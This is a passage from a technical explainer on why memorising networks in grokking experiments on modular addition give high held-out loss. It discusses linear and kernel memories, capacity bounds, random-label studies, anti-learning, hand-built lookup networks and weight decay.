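where $X_i$ is a stored example, $h_i$ its corner of the polygon, h the hidden vector of the current input and b a constant vector. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Without b, this is the linear memory again. The corner next to the right one contributes with a weight of 0.31 in a pentagon and 0.98 in a polygon with thirty corners. A negative b removes these contributions, provided that the weights are large enough to leave a gap between the right corner and its neighbours. Henighan and colleagues point out that a network could store any number of such examples this way if its arithmetic were infinitely precise.

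This correction is tuned to the corners. An unseen input that has nothing in common with the stored examples produces a hidden vector near zero, and b removes whatever is left. The output is then close to zero, which is this task's equivalent of a uniform output. An input that shares features with several stored examples can produce a hidden vector anywhere in the plane, and its reconstruction contains parts of those examples.

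The researchers rescaled every input to length 1, so a network that always output zero would have a loss of exactly 1. The average test loss peaked at only about 1.01, at dataset sizes between the small sets that the network memorised and the large ones from which it learned features. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, found the same three stages, but his test losses in the middle stage reached 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference, though the team suspected a mismatch in the training settings. Jermyn also found that the weights grew with the size of the dataset and shrank rapidly once the network had learned general features. Larger weights magnify partial matches as well as full ones.

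These networks minimise squared error and have two hidden values in most of the experiments, so the figures do not apply to classifiers. The team also calls its account of memorisation naive and expects it to be too simple for real models.

### The smallest possible cost for a linear classifier

The linear memory adds up its examples. Training can find better weights, and for linear classifiers with two classes, a result from physics shows exactly how much interference those weights can avoid.

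Suppose each of N inputs consists of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and a coin flip decides each label. The classifier outputs a score w·x, which is the difference between the logits of the two classes. Since the labels are random, there is no rule to learn and the classifier can only memorise. On a new input, its score is normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the length of w, and the classifier is right half the time.

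In the 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how confidently such a classifier can fit its training data. Let κ be the largest margin that w can achieve on every training example at once, divided by the length of w. For large N and d, it satisfies

$$\frac{d}{N} = \int_{-\kappa}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t+\kappa)^2\,dt = (1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa) + \kappa\,\varphi(\kappa),$$

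where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a draw below a given value. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) gives the integral and the argument behind it, which rests on a physicists' technique without a full proof. According to *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013), mathematicians have since proved the formula for margins of zero or more.

A margin of at least 13.8 on every training example keeps the loss on each to at most one millionth of a nat. The shortest w that achieves this margin has length 13.8/κ, which is also the standard deviation of the held-out scores. The held-out loss is the average of $\ln(1+e^{s})$ over a normal variable s with that standard deviation.

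| Dimensions and examples | κ | Standard deviation of held-out scores | Held-out loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1.5d | 0.19 | 74 | 29.6 |
| d = N | 0.47 | 29.3 | 11.7 |
| d = 2N | 1.03 | 13.3 | 5.4 |
| d = 10N | 3.00 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| d = 100N | 9.95 | 1.4 | 0.90 |

A uniform output over two classes gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. With as many dimensions as examples, the classifier's held-out loss is 17 times that, even though its accuracy is exactly 50%.

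These are the lowest losses that any linear classifier with this training margin can have. Any other w that kept every training example at 13.8 or above would be longer and would spread the held-out scores further. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the direction with the largest margin, but even training that finds this direction produces these losses.

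With many dimensions per example, κ is close to $\sqrt{d/N}$ and the spread of the held-out scores is close to $13.8\sqrt{N/d}$, as in the simple linear memory. With few dimensions, the training examples also interfere with each other. The weights must then be much larger to keep the worst-placed example at the required margin, so the spread at d = N is 29.3 instead of 13.8. At two examples per dimension, κ reaches zero and no weights, however large, can still fit the training examples. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) credits this limit to Cover, who found it about two decades before Gardner.

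Interference shrinks slowly as dimensions are added. For large d, the excess over chance is about 24N/d nats, so reducing it to 0.01 nats would take about 2,400 dimensions per example. While the excess is small, it is also proportional to the square of the required margin, so a classifier that had to reach a margin of only 2 would need about one-fiftieth as many dimensions for the same excess.

The assumptions favour the classifier, because random inputs are spread evenly over all the dimensions. Inputs with shared parts, such as pairs of numbers, are concentrated in fewer dimensions. A network with hidden layers can create dimensions that a linear classifier lacks, but the formula does not give their number.

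### Random labels in deep networks

Deep networks can memorise random labels on real images too. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained five standard networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random one. The networks fitted the random labels of between 99.3% and 100% of the 50,000 training images. A linear classifier on the 3,072 pixel values would reach Cover's limit at about 6,100 images, even with only two classes.

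| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 82.00% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 10.61% |

All the figures are for training without weight decay or altered copies of the images. Chance accuracy is 10%, and with 10,000 test images, random variation in accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. The accuracies with random labels are consistent with guessing.

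Fitting random labels required no change to the learning rate and took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million training images, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was surprising. If training could only reach simple functions, the random labels would have caused errors on the training set, but the errors appeared only on the test set. The same networks do well on real labels, so being able to memorise does not prevent them from learning a rule when there is one.

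A network with chance accuracy can have any loss from 2.30 nats upwards. To tell whether its outputs are uniform or confidently wrong, one has to know how it produces its predictions.

### Guessing one input at a time

If 30% of cat pictures carry a particular wrong label, a predictor can express that uncertainty by giving every cat a 30% probability of that label, or by confidently assigning the label to 30% of the cats. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) found that the classes chosen by networks trained to zero training error follow the second pattern.

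Researchers divided CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and relabelled 30% of the training cats as objects. A classifier that minimised errors would label every test cat an animal, because 70% of the training cats had that label. The trained network labelled about 30% of the test cats as objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats. The pattern did not appear when the researchers stopped training early, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, or in a simpler network that could not reliably tell cats from dogs.

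Another experiment used ten classes of unequal size, from 500 training images in the smallest to 5,000 in the largest. Networks and other classifiers that fitted all the training labels misclassified between 9% and 41% of the test images. Even the worst assigned roughly the right share of images to each class.

A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, so if 30% of the training cats have the wrong label, about 30% of the test cats get it too. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that their conjecture holds for this classifier under mild conditions, and they suspect something similar happens in networks. Copying from one neighbour is the extreme case of a weighted sum of stored answers, in which a single answer has all the weight.

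They examined only the class that each network chose, not its probabilities. But the two patterns lead to very different losses. If 30% of the test cats are also mislabelled, a predictor that reports 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61 nats on them. A predictor that picks a label at random in those proportions, and gives it a probability of 99.9999%, disagrees with the test label 42% of the time and has an average loss of 5.8 nats.

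The same reasoning applies to a memorising network on modular addition. Every answer is equally common in the training set, so its guesses over thousands of held-out pairs would be spread about evenly over the 113 answers, and the average of its outputs would be nearly flat. But cross-entropy is calculated for each output separately, so a flat average doesn't lower the loss.

### Can accuracy also fall below chance?

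With random labels, an unseen image's neighbours carry no information about its label, so accuracy stays at chance. In modular addition, an unseen pair's neighbours are misleading. The training pairs most similar to (a, b) share one of its numbers, and changing only the other number always changes the answer, so these pairs support only wrong answers.

In the hand-worked kernel predictor, held-out accuracy is zero because the correct answer always has a logit of 0, while dozens of wrong answers have logits of 5 or 10. These logits also raise the loss to 12.3 nats. Of that total, 4.7 nats are the chance level, 4.6 come from the uneven logits, and 3.0 come from the correct logit being below the average.

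Such a predictor is never right, but its outputs still contain some information about the answer. Choosing at random among the classes with the lowest logit would be correct about 1.8% of the time, twice the chance rate. If the predictor had stored 80% of the table, few wrong answers would lack support, so the same method would be correct about 22% of the time.

Researchers call this kind of below-chance performance anti-learning. The smallest example is exclusive-or, or addition modulo 2, which takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If we hold out (0, 0), its nearest neighbours are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both have the answer 1, so a method that relies on similarity predicts 1 when the correct answer is 0. The same happens if we hold out any of the other three inputs.

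*Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) describes tests on three larger datasets built from exclusive-or. When the researchers held out one example at a time, Naive Bayes, a simple method that considers each input variable separately, misclassified every one. A neural network's accuracy was over 90% with some ways of dividing the data but well below 50% when each held-out part was small. In the full datasets, no single variable helps predict the class. Removing one example makes its class slightly less common among the remaining examples that resemble it, which pushes the prediction towards the other class.

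The effect may also occur in natural data. In *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013), several methods scored slightly but significantly below 50% on unseen patients, and reversing the predictions gave better results than any ordinary method the researchers tried. The best reversed accuracy was only about 59%, so this evidence is much weaker than that from the constructed datasets.

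Measured accuracies on modular arithmetic are consistent with this explanation. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained kernel predictors on arithmetic modulo 61, including one with the squared kernel used above. They solved for the stored vectors exactly instead of adding up the answers. Their method adapts the kernel to the data in repeated rounds. Training accuracy was 100% in every round, but test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight, even though the kernel was gradually improving. A two-layer network trained on half the table also had a period of 100% training accuracy and 0% test accuracy.

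In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on 80% of an addition table after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the training labels, including the random ones, and its test accuracy was 0. With a small amount of weight decay, it still fitted the random labels but also got almost all the test pairs right. Memorised answers therefore do not always ruin the output on unseen pairs, at least when the network has also learned the rule.

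Mallinar and colleagues describe their near-zero accuracy as the random level, but random guessing modulo 61 is right 1.6% of the time. On the half of the table held out from their network, random guessing would get about 30 answers right, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting none. A reported 0% is therefore strong evidence of below-chance accuracy if it means no correct answers, but much weaker evidence if it was read from a curve on a 0–100% scale, where 1.6% would be hard to see.

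Swapping the two numbers can have the opposite effect. The pairs (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer, so a network that treats them as similar gets one right by memorising the other. In the 226-number encoding, the two pairs have nothing in common unless a and b are equal, because the encoding marks the first and second numbers separately. A transformer represents a number in much the same way in either position, so it can more easily treat (a, b) and (b, a) as similar.

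*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports both effects. Early in training, test accuracy fell from 5% to 0% while training accuracy rose, which is evidence that learning the training pairs can lower accuracy on held-out pairs. By the end of the memorising phase, the network was right on every held-out pair whose twin it had trained on and wrong on all the others.

The balance between these effects is unknown for the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. About 30% of its held-out pairs have a twin in the training set, so answering all of those correctly would have put its held-out accuracy near 30%. Accuracy in 575-lab's rerun was near chance, so the twins cannot have had that much influence there, but they may have had enough to offset the misleading evidence from other pairs.

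Theory does not settle the question either. Mohamadi and colleagues studied kernel methods that learn equally well however the numbers or answers are relabelled. For such a method, an addition table is no easier to learn than the same table with its rows, columns and answers shuffled. They proved that the method's average squared error is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero, unless the method trains on at least some fixed fraction of the table. This bound allows a kernel method to do somewhat better than the zero predictor, and it does not cover cross-entropy. They note that a large squared error does not imply a large classification error, and they leave a bound on accuracy as an open problem.

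Nobody appears to have published how many of the 8,939 held-out pairs Nanda's network answers correctly at the height of memorisation, which would settle whether its accuracy falls below chance. Guessing would give about 79 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 9, so a total below 60 would be good evidence of below-chance accuracy. Counting the pairs without a trained twin separately would remove the main effect that raises accuracy.

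## What it would take to be flat only on unseen inputs

A network can easily give a flat output on every input. If its output weights are all zero, so are its 113 logits, and its loss is 4.73 nats on training and held-out pairs alike. Being flat only on held-out pairs is harder, because a memorising network must also be almost certain about the 3,830 training pairs. Its output therefore has to depend on whether a pair was in the training set.

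Nanda described this as a computation that detects unfamiliar inputs. A small hand-built network shows what it could look like and what resources it would need.

### One hidden unit per training pair

The network uses the 226-number encoding from the kernel example, in which $x_a$ is the entry for a as the first number and $y_b$ the entry for b as the second. Each training pair (a, b) has its own hidden unit,

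$$h_{ab} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_a + y_b - 1).$$

The unit outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on its own pair. If only one of the two numbers matches, it outputs 0. If neither matches, the sum is −1, which ReLU sets to 0. A weight of L connects each unit to the logit of its pair's answer.

Every training pair then has a logit of L for the correct answer and 0 for the other 112. No unit responds to an unseen pair, so all its logits are zero and the output is exactly uniform. With L = 15, the training loss is about 0.00003 nats and the held-out loss is ln 113.

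This network's output is flat when nothing matches, without any part that detects unfamiliar pairs. The computation can therefore be simpler than Nanda's description makes it sound. Matching is the difficult part, because each unit needs a threshold high enough that one matching number alone doesn't activate it.

The network needs 3,830 hidden units, compared with 512 in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. To find its squared weight norm, let each unit have input weights of s, a threshold of s and an output weight of L/s, which leaves the logits unchanged for any s. The squared norm per pair is then

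$$3s^2 + \frac{L^2}{s^2} \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{3}\,L,$$

with equality when $s^2 = L/\sqrt{3}$. For L = 15, the minimum is 52 per pair, or about 199,000 in total. The input weights are then about 2.9 and the output weights about 5.1. Without the thresholds in the count, the total would be about 162,000.

A lower threshold would not save anything on this training set. With a threshold of t between 0 and 1, a unit would output 2 − t on its own pair and 1 − t on every pair that shares one of its numbers. For a typical training pair, about ten wrong answers would get support from both of its numbers. The correct answer would lead them by only t times the output weight, and the squared norm needed for a lead of M would be

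$$\frac{2M\sqrt{2+t^2}}{t}$$

per pair. This is 3.5M for a threshold of 1 and 6M for a threshold of one half, and it grows without limit as t approaches zero. Training pairs that share numbers therefore already favour precise matching, and the unseen pairs benefit although they play no part in training.

With a sparser training set, matching pairs exactly would take larger weights than fitting the training data requires. Suppose there were only 113 training pairs and no two shared a first or a second number. The units would then need no threshold, and the squared norm would fall from 3.5L to 1.4L per pair. But each unit would also respond at half strength to unseen pairs that share one of its numbers. With L = 15, an unseen pair would typically have two wrong answers with logits of 7.5, and its loss would be about 8.2 nats. Weight decay would favour this network because its norm is smaller,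 even though its held-out loss is worse.

### Fewer units, larger weights

Three units per answer are enough, so the network doesn't strictly need one for every pair. The total is 339 units, which is fewer than the transformer has.

For each answer c, assign a whole-number code to every first number and every second number so that the two codes add up to zero only on the training pairs whose answer is c. This is always possible, because each first number gives the answer c with exactly one second number. The roughly 34 training pairs with that answer can use codes v and −v, with a different v for each pair and with 0 and 1 left out. All remaining first numbers get the code 0, and all remaining second numbers get −1. Three ReLU units then turn the sum of the codes, u, into a spike:

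$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u-1),$$

which is 1 when u = 0 and 0 at every other whole number. The logit of c is L times this spike.

This network's output is also certain on the training pairs and exactly flat on the rest, but its codes run up to about 18, and its units have to cancel large values precisely. At a logit of 15, its squared norm is about 1.2 million, six times that of the larger network. A network can therefore use fewer units if its weights are larger.

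Neither design fits directly into the transformer, which represents each number as a vector with 128 entries instead of giving each number its own input. Both designs give upper bounds on what it takes to be flat only on unseen inputs, and there may be other designs that need less.

### The norms of real memorising networks

Real networks memorise with much smaller weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a squared norm of about 3,900 in transformers that had memorised addition modulo 97, and about 9,600 for multiplication. If the training set is 30% of the table, or 2,823 pairs, the network with one unit per pair needs a squared norm of about 147,000 to reach a logit of 15, which is 38 times the measured value for addition.

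A transformer may have smaller logits than this when it first fits its training data. But even for a logit of 7, which gives the correct answer a probability of 92%, the hand-built network would need a squared norm of about 68,000, about 18 times the measured value. With a squared norm of 3,900, it could reach a logit of 0.4 and would give the correct answer a probability of 1.5%. The comparison is rough, because a transformer multiplies more weight matrices and can get larger logits from the same norm, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that real networks do not store each pair separately.

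A network that has learned to add needs an even smaller norm. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, the squared norm was 7.5 to 28.5 times as large after memorisation as after generalisation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a delay between memorisation and generalisation. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation, with a median of 42% of its value at memorisation, or about 18% when squared.

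Varma and colleagues measured how the weight norm needed to memorise training data depends on the amount of data. They trained transformers on the addition table modulo 113 with completely random labels, so that the networks could only memorise. They varied the weight decay, the random seed and the number of training examples, and recorded each network's weight norm and the logit of the correct training answer. At a given logit, networks that had memorised more examples had larger norms. Networks that had learned to add needed the same norm however many examples they trained on.

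Their reason is that a memorising network must change for almost every new example, and each change increases its norm. A network that already predicts the new example correctly can stay as it is. The hand-built network follows the same pattern, since its squared norm is proportional to the number of stored pairs.

The measurements varied widely between random seeds. Memorising networks had a much wider range of norms than networks that had learned to add, and those with the smallest norms were more efficient. The team had guessed that norm and logits would follow a power law, but the results did not seem to support this. They later cautioned that networks trained on random labels may differ from the memorising part of a network that is also learning to add. They measured only the logits for training answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks were flat on other inputs.

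A large norm is a disadvantage only if training penalises it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that without weight decay, the norm rose continuously on addition and subtraction, but the networks generalised. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a network trained without weight decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 also had a rising norm after memorisation, which did not harm its test performance. Penalties on other measures of weight size had much the same effect on generalisation as ordinary weight decay. One of these, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, would penalise the hand-built network less heavily, because only about 15,000 of its weights are nonzero.

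### Spikes in regression

Statisticians have studied a related problem in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. A model that fits noisy training values exactly has memorised the noise, and statisticians have asked whether this also spoils its predictions on other inputs.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, show that whether a function can fit noise and still predict well depends on how steep it is. They consider kernel predictors on inputs with a fixed number of dimensions. For a broad class of standard kernels, they prove that if a function fits part of the noise and is not much steeper than the smoothest function through all the training points, its average squared error stays above a fixed multiple of the noise variance, however many training examples there are.

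The proof adds up the regions where fitting noise causes error. Fitting a noisy value pulls the function away from the truth at that point, and a function of limited steepness can return only gradually. The error therefore affects a region around the point with about 1/n of the volume of the space. With n such points, the regions together cover a constant share of the space.

Much steeper functions avoid this problem. Haas and colleagues added a very narrow kernel, multiplied by a small constant, to an ordinary smooth one. The narrow kernel is close to zero for any two different training points, so each training example gets its own spike, which fits its noise. The smooth part then behaves as if it had been trained with a penalty and did not have to fit the noise. They prove that if the spikes have suitable widths and heights, the predictions approach the true function as the amount of training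 data grows, while the model still fits every training value exactly.

They also built this behaviour into a neural network with 20,000 hidden units by adding a small, fast wave to the ReLU function. The wave's height was only about 0.014, but it oscillated so quickly that its steepest slope was about 1.4, greater than that of ReLU. On 15 noisy points around a circle, an ordinary ReLU network fitted the noise and predicted poorly between the points. The network with the added wave also fitted all the points, but its predictions were close to the best possible. The wave's contribution spiked at each training point and returned to zero between them.

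The hand-built network for addition consists only of such spikes on a flat background. This design would work badly in regression, because the predictions would fall to zero between the training points and lose the underlying trend. But for a network that has not learned to add, zero logits are the best available prediction on unseen inputs, so returning to them does no harm.

The comparison has limits. In a fixed number of dimensions, training points get closer together as their number grows, so the spikes must get narrower. In the 226-number encoding, different pairs are always at least √2 apart, however many are in the training set. A logit that falls from 15 to 0 over that distance has an average slope of about 11, and this slope need not increase as the network stores more pairs. The theorems also concern squared error, not cross-entropy.

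### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In ordinary networks, memorisation is somewhere between harmless and ruinous. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their test error as training data grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value. It is tempered if the error settles above that but remains finite in regression, or below that of random guessing in classification. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit in regression, or reaches that of random guessing in classification.

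For kernel predictors, the effect of memorising noise on test error depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how readily it fits different patterns, from smooth to rapidly varying. If the i-th largest eigenvalue falls like $i^{-\alpha}$ with α above 1, a predictor that fits noisy data exactly has a final test error of α times the noise variance. This includes the noise in the test values, so memorisation adds α − 1 times the variance. For the kernels that describe very wide ReLU networks, it adds about 1/d of the variance in d dimensions. With the much smoother Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power, overfitting is catastrophic. These results rely on an approximation from physics that agrees well with experiments but has no full proof.

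In this theory, a fixed penalty on the size of the function makes overfitting benign because the predictor no longer fits the noise exactly. Similarly, in experiments, image networks that fitted all their noisy labels had tempered errors, while those stopped early came close to the best possible error.

These categories do not distinguish a flat memorising network from a confident one, because for classification they are based on error rate, which does not depend on confidence. Even a tempered classifier can therefore have a higher loss than a uniform guess. If it is wrong on 10% of test inputs in a two-class problem and always puts 99.9999% on its chosen class, its average loss is 1.4 nats, compared with 0.69 for a uniform guess. The theory explains how memorised noise affects the answers between training points, but not how confident those answers are.

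### Storing the list of training pairs

A network that is flat only on unseen pairs has to contain a complete list of its training pairs, because anyone could recover the list by checking which outputs are confident. Specifying which 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs are in the training set takes about 11,200 bits, or 2.9 bits per training pair. If the network hasn't learned to add, storing the answers takes another 6.8 bits per pair. A network that can give any output on unseen pairs doesn't need the list.

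The transformer has roughly 226,000 weights, so storing the list takes only about 0.05 bits per weight, and storing the list and the answers together takes about 0.17. Storage alone is therefore unlikely to prevent the transformer from being flat only on unseen inputs, although training may not find weights that use this capacity well.

Storage matters more when a network has to pick out a few known items from a very large number of possible ones. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, analyse a memory that stores a set of facts and gives each possible statement a score for how likely it is to be in the set. They prove that the memory needs about

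$$n \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)$$

bits for n facts, where $\mu_K$ is the distribution of its scores on stored facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution on everything else. If the memory accepts every stored fact and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the other statements, this comes to log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Halving the number of false acceptances therefore costs one more bit per fact. Ten bits per fact leave about one false acceptance in a thousand.

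A memory with limited space gets the lowest average cross-entropy loss by giving most unfamiliar statements a score of zero and the rest the same high score as a stored fact, rather than giving them all moderate scores. Guo and Li found this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger language models trained further on made-up identifiers and real book numbers.

In their setting, the loss also counts confident mistakes on statements outside the set. Nanda says a memorising classifier lacks this signal, so supplying it would not guarantee that the network is flat only on unseen inputs if its capacity were too small. But their theorem assumes that the stored facts are a vanishingly small share of all possible statements, and 30% of the addition table is far from that. Their scores also measure whether an item belongs to the set, not which of 113 answers is correct.

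### What training and weight decay do to unseen outputs

We can extend the hand-built network with 8,939 more units, one for each held-out pair, each giving a logit of 15 to a wrong answer. This raises the held-out loss from 4.73 to 15 nats but does not change the training loss. The new units output zero on every training pair, so the gradient of the training loss with respect to their weights is exactly zero. Nanda is therefore right that training on the loss alone would never correct these outputs.

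Weight decay would correct the wrong logits. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the settings Varma and colleagues used, each AdamW step reduces every weight by 0.1%. A logit here is the product of an input weight and an output weight, so it falls by about 0.2% per step. The wrong logits would drop from 15 to 0.1 in about 2,500 steps, and the held-out outputs would be nearly flat again even though the network had not trained on any held-out pair. A network can therefore become flat on unseen inputs without any reward for it, if the weights that disturb those outputs serve no other purpose.

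Interference between stored answers comes from the same weights that fit the training pairs. When weight decay shrinks these weights, the logits on the training pairs also fall, and the gradient restores them. In the linear memory from the previous section, for example, the standard deviation of the logits on unseen pairs is always about 0.26 times the logit of a stored answer, so weight decay can only shrink both together.

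| Logit of the stored answer | Probability of the correct answer on training pairs | Held-out loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 57% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.5% | about 7.5 |
| 15 | 99.997% | about 10 |
| 23 | 99.999999% | 15 to 16 |

The probabilities are based on the assumption that training has removed interference between the training pairs. At every scale, the memory's predictions are either uncertain on its training pairs or clearly worse than chance on the other pairs.

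In the hand-built network, weight decay has no such trade-off to make. Suppose training minimises cross-entropy plus the same weight penalty as before, with strength α. If q is the probability of the correct answer on a training pair, the two terms balance when

$$1 - q = \sqrt{3}\,N\alpha,$$

where N is the number of training pairs. With N = 3,830, an α above about 0.00015 makes the penalty dominate, and the best weights are all zero. The network is then flat everywhere. Below that value, it becomes confident on the training pairs and stays exactly flat on the rest. For 99% on the training pairs, α has to be about 0.0000015. By Barron and colleagues' calculation, a weight decay of 1 under AdamW is equivalent to an α of only 0.00000001 near the balance point, so fitting the training pairs wins easily.

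Weight decay also affects which kind of memorising network develops. Varma and colleagues analysed a network that combines several mechanisms with identical training logits but different norms. If the logits grow at least as fast as the square of the weights, the combined loss is lowest when the mechanism with the smallest norm produces all the logits. If they grow more slowly, the other mechanisms also contribute. In the team's simulation, logits grew as the weights to the power 1.2, so a mechanism with 18 times the squared norm of another would contribute about one seventy-fifth as much to the logits.

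Neither calculation covers what the mechanisms do on unseen inputs. If a network could memorise either with a separate unit for each pair or with shared weights at one-eighteenth of the squared norm, weight decay would favour the shared weights and the interference they cause. Weight decay removes disturbances from idle weights, but it also discourages the large, specialised weights that would prevent the other disturbances. This is a reason not to treat it simply as a force towards flat outputs.

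Training therefore favours shared weights, because they have a smaller norm and the training loss does not include the errors they cause on held-out pairs. Language models do contain neurons that flatten their outputs, but they train on text where confident guesses are often wrong.

The evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributes in the transformer that Nanda described. One way to find out would be to add some of the unseen pairs to the same network's training data, with uniform targets, and test it on the rest. If the network became flat on the added pairs with little increase in norm, the missing signal would have been the main obstacle for those pairs. Its outputs on the remaining pairs would show whether it had learned to be flat on unfamiliar inputs in general or had only memorised the added pairs.

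## Why held-out loss stays high after a correct rule has formed

A network that has memorised its training pairs starts learning addition thousands of epochs before its held-out accuracy jumps. The new rule raises the logits of the right answers on unseen pairs, but at first memorisation raises the logits of wrong answers more. Held-out loss stays high until the rule's logits grow to match those from memorisation.

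### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the weights of their trained transformer. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then gives each possible answer c a logit proportional to

$$\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\Big),$$

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

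A single wave of this kind barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong ones, which get 99.8% of the maximum. The main network uses five waves, whose k values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) the researchers call the key frequencies. Each wave comes close to its peak at different wrong answers, so their sum is clearly highest at the correct one. Waves at these frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the trained network's logits.

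### Restricted and excluded loss

For each of the 113 classes, the network produces one logit for each of the 12,769 pairs. A Fourier transform rewrites these 12,769 numbers as a sum of 12,769 waves. Nanda and colleagues used this to calculate two further losses at each stage of training:

- Restricted loss keeps only a constant and the 20 waves that belong to the rule, and discards everything else.
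- Excluded loss removes the rule's waves and keeps the rest. The researchers calculated it on the training pairs, to see how well the network would do there without the rule.

The method works because memorised answers have no regular period. The training pairs are chosen at random, so what the network stores about them should spread over all the waves. If it spreads evenly, keeping only 20 of the 12,769 waves shrinks the memorised logits to about 4% of their original size, while removing those 20 barely changes them. In the linear memory described earlier, the logits on unseen pairs had a standard deviation of about 5.9. Keeping only the 20 waves would reduce this to 0.23, which would add less than 0.03 nats to the loss.

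Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises, so the network is coming to depend on the rule even for pairs it had already memorised. The restricted loss falls, which means the rule alone gives better and better answers. The held-out loss, which is computed from all the logits, shows no such improvement.

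The researchers plotted both measures as curves and gave exact values only for the finished network. Its loss was 0.00000024 nats with all its logits and 0.00000007 with only the key frequencies, so the other components still raised the loss slightly after cleanup. Both measures also require knowing the key frequencies, which the researchers found by examining the finished network, so they could not have used the measures to predict the jump.

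### Adding the two sets of logits

A simple model shows how a good rule can coexist with a loss above chance. Varma and colleagues treat the network as two circuits, or internal mechanisms, whose logits add up. On any pair, the rule adds g to the correct answer. Memorisation adds m to the correct answer on a training pair, but to some wrong answer on a held-out pair. With K classes, the held-out loss is then

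$$\ln\big(1 + e^{m-g} + (K-2)\,e^{-g}\big).$$

Suppose m is 15 and K is 113. Without a rule, the held-out loss is 15 nats. It falls to the chance level of 4.73 only when g reaches about 10.3. The network keeps giving the wrong answer until g passes 15, where the loss is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

The training loss depends only on the sum g + m, so logits can shift from memorisation to the rule without changing the loss. The next table keeps the sum at 23, roughly the logit at which weight decay stops confidence from growing under AdamW, so the training loss is about 0.00000001 nats in every row. The two middle columns give the model's versions of restricted and excluded loss.

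| g (rule) | m (memorisation) | Loss from the rule alone | Training loss from memorisation alone | Held-out loss of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 4.73 | 0.00000001 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.56 | 0.000002 | 13.0 |
| 9 | 14 | 0.01 | 0.00009 | 5.0 |
| 11.5 | 11.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.00003 | 0.04 | 0.0009 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.0000002 | 1.9 | 0.0000003 |

In the third row, the rule alone would give the correct answer a probability of almost 99%, yet the whole network has a slightly higher loss than a uniform guess. The loss falls below the chance level when g is about 9.1, but accuracy stays at zero until g passes 11.5. Between those values, the network has a lower loss than a uniform guess but gets every held-out pair wrong. At g = 11, it gives the correct answer a probability of 27% and a wrong one 73%.

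If we assume that everything outside the key frequencies is memorisation, the model gives g as about 21 and m as about 5.6 for the finished network of Nanda and colleagues. By the end of training, the remaining memorisation is far too weak to change an answer.

The model simplifies real networks, where memorised logits differ from pair to pair and usually favour several wrong answers, and where the rule's waves also give wrong answers unequal logits. Varma and colleagues intended their simulation to show which conditions are enough for a delayed jump, and they warn against using it to predict the timing in real networks.

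### Why the balance shifts

Varma and colleagues list three conditions for the delay. The network must be able to represent a rule that generalises, this rule must produce a given logit with a smaller weight norm than memorisation does, and the network must learn the rule more slowly than it memorises the training data.

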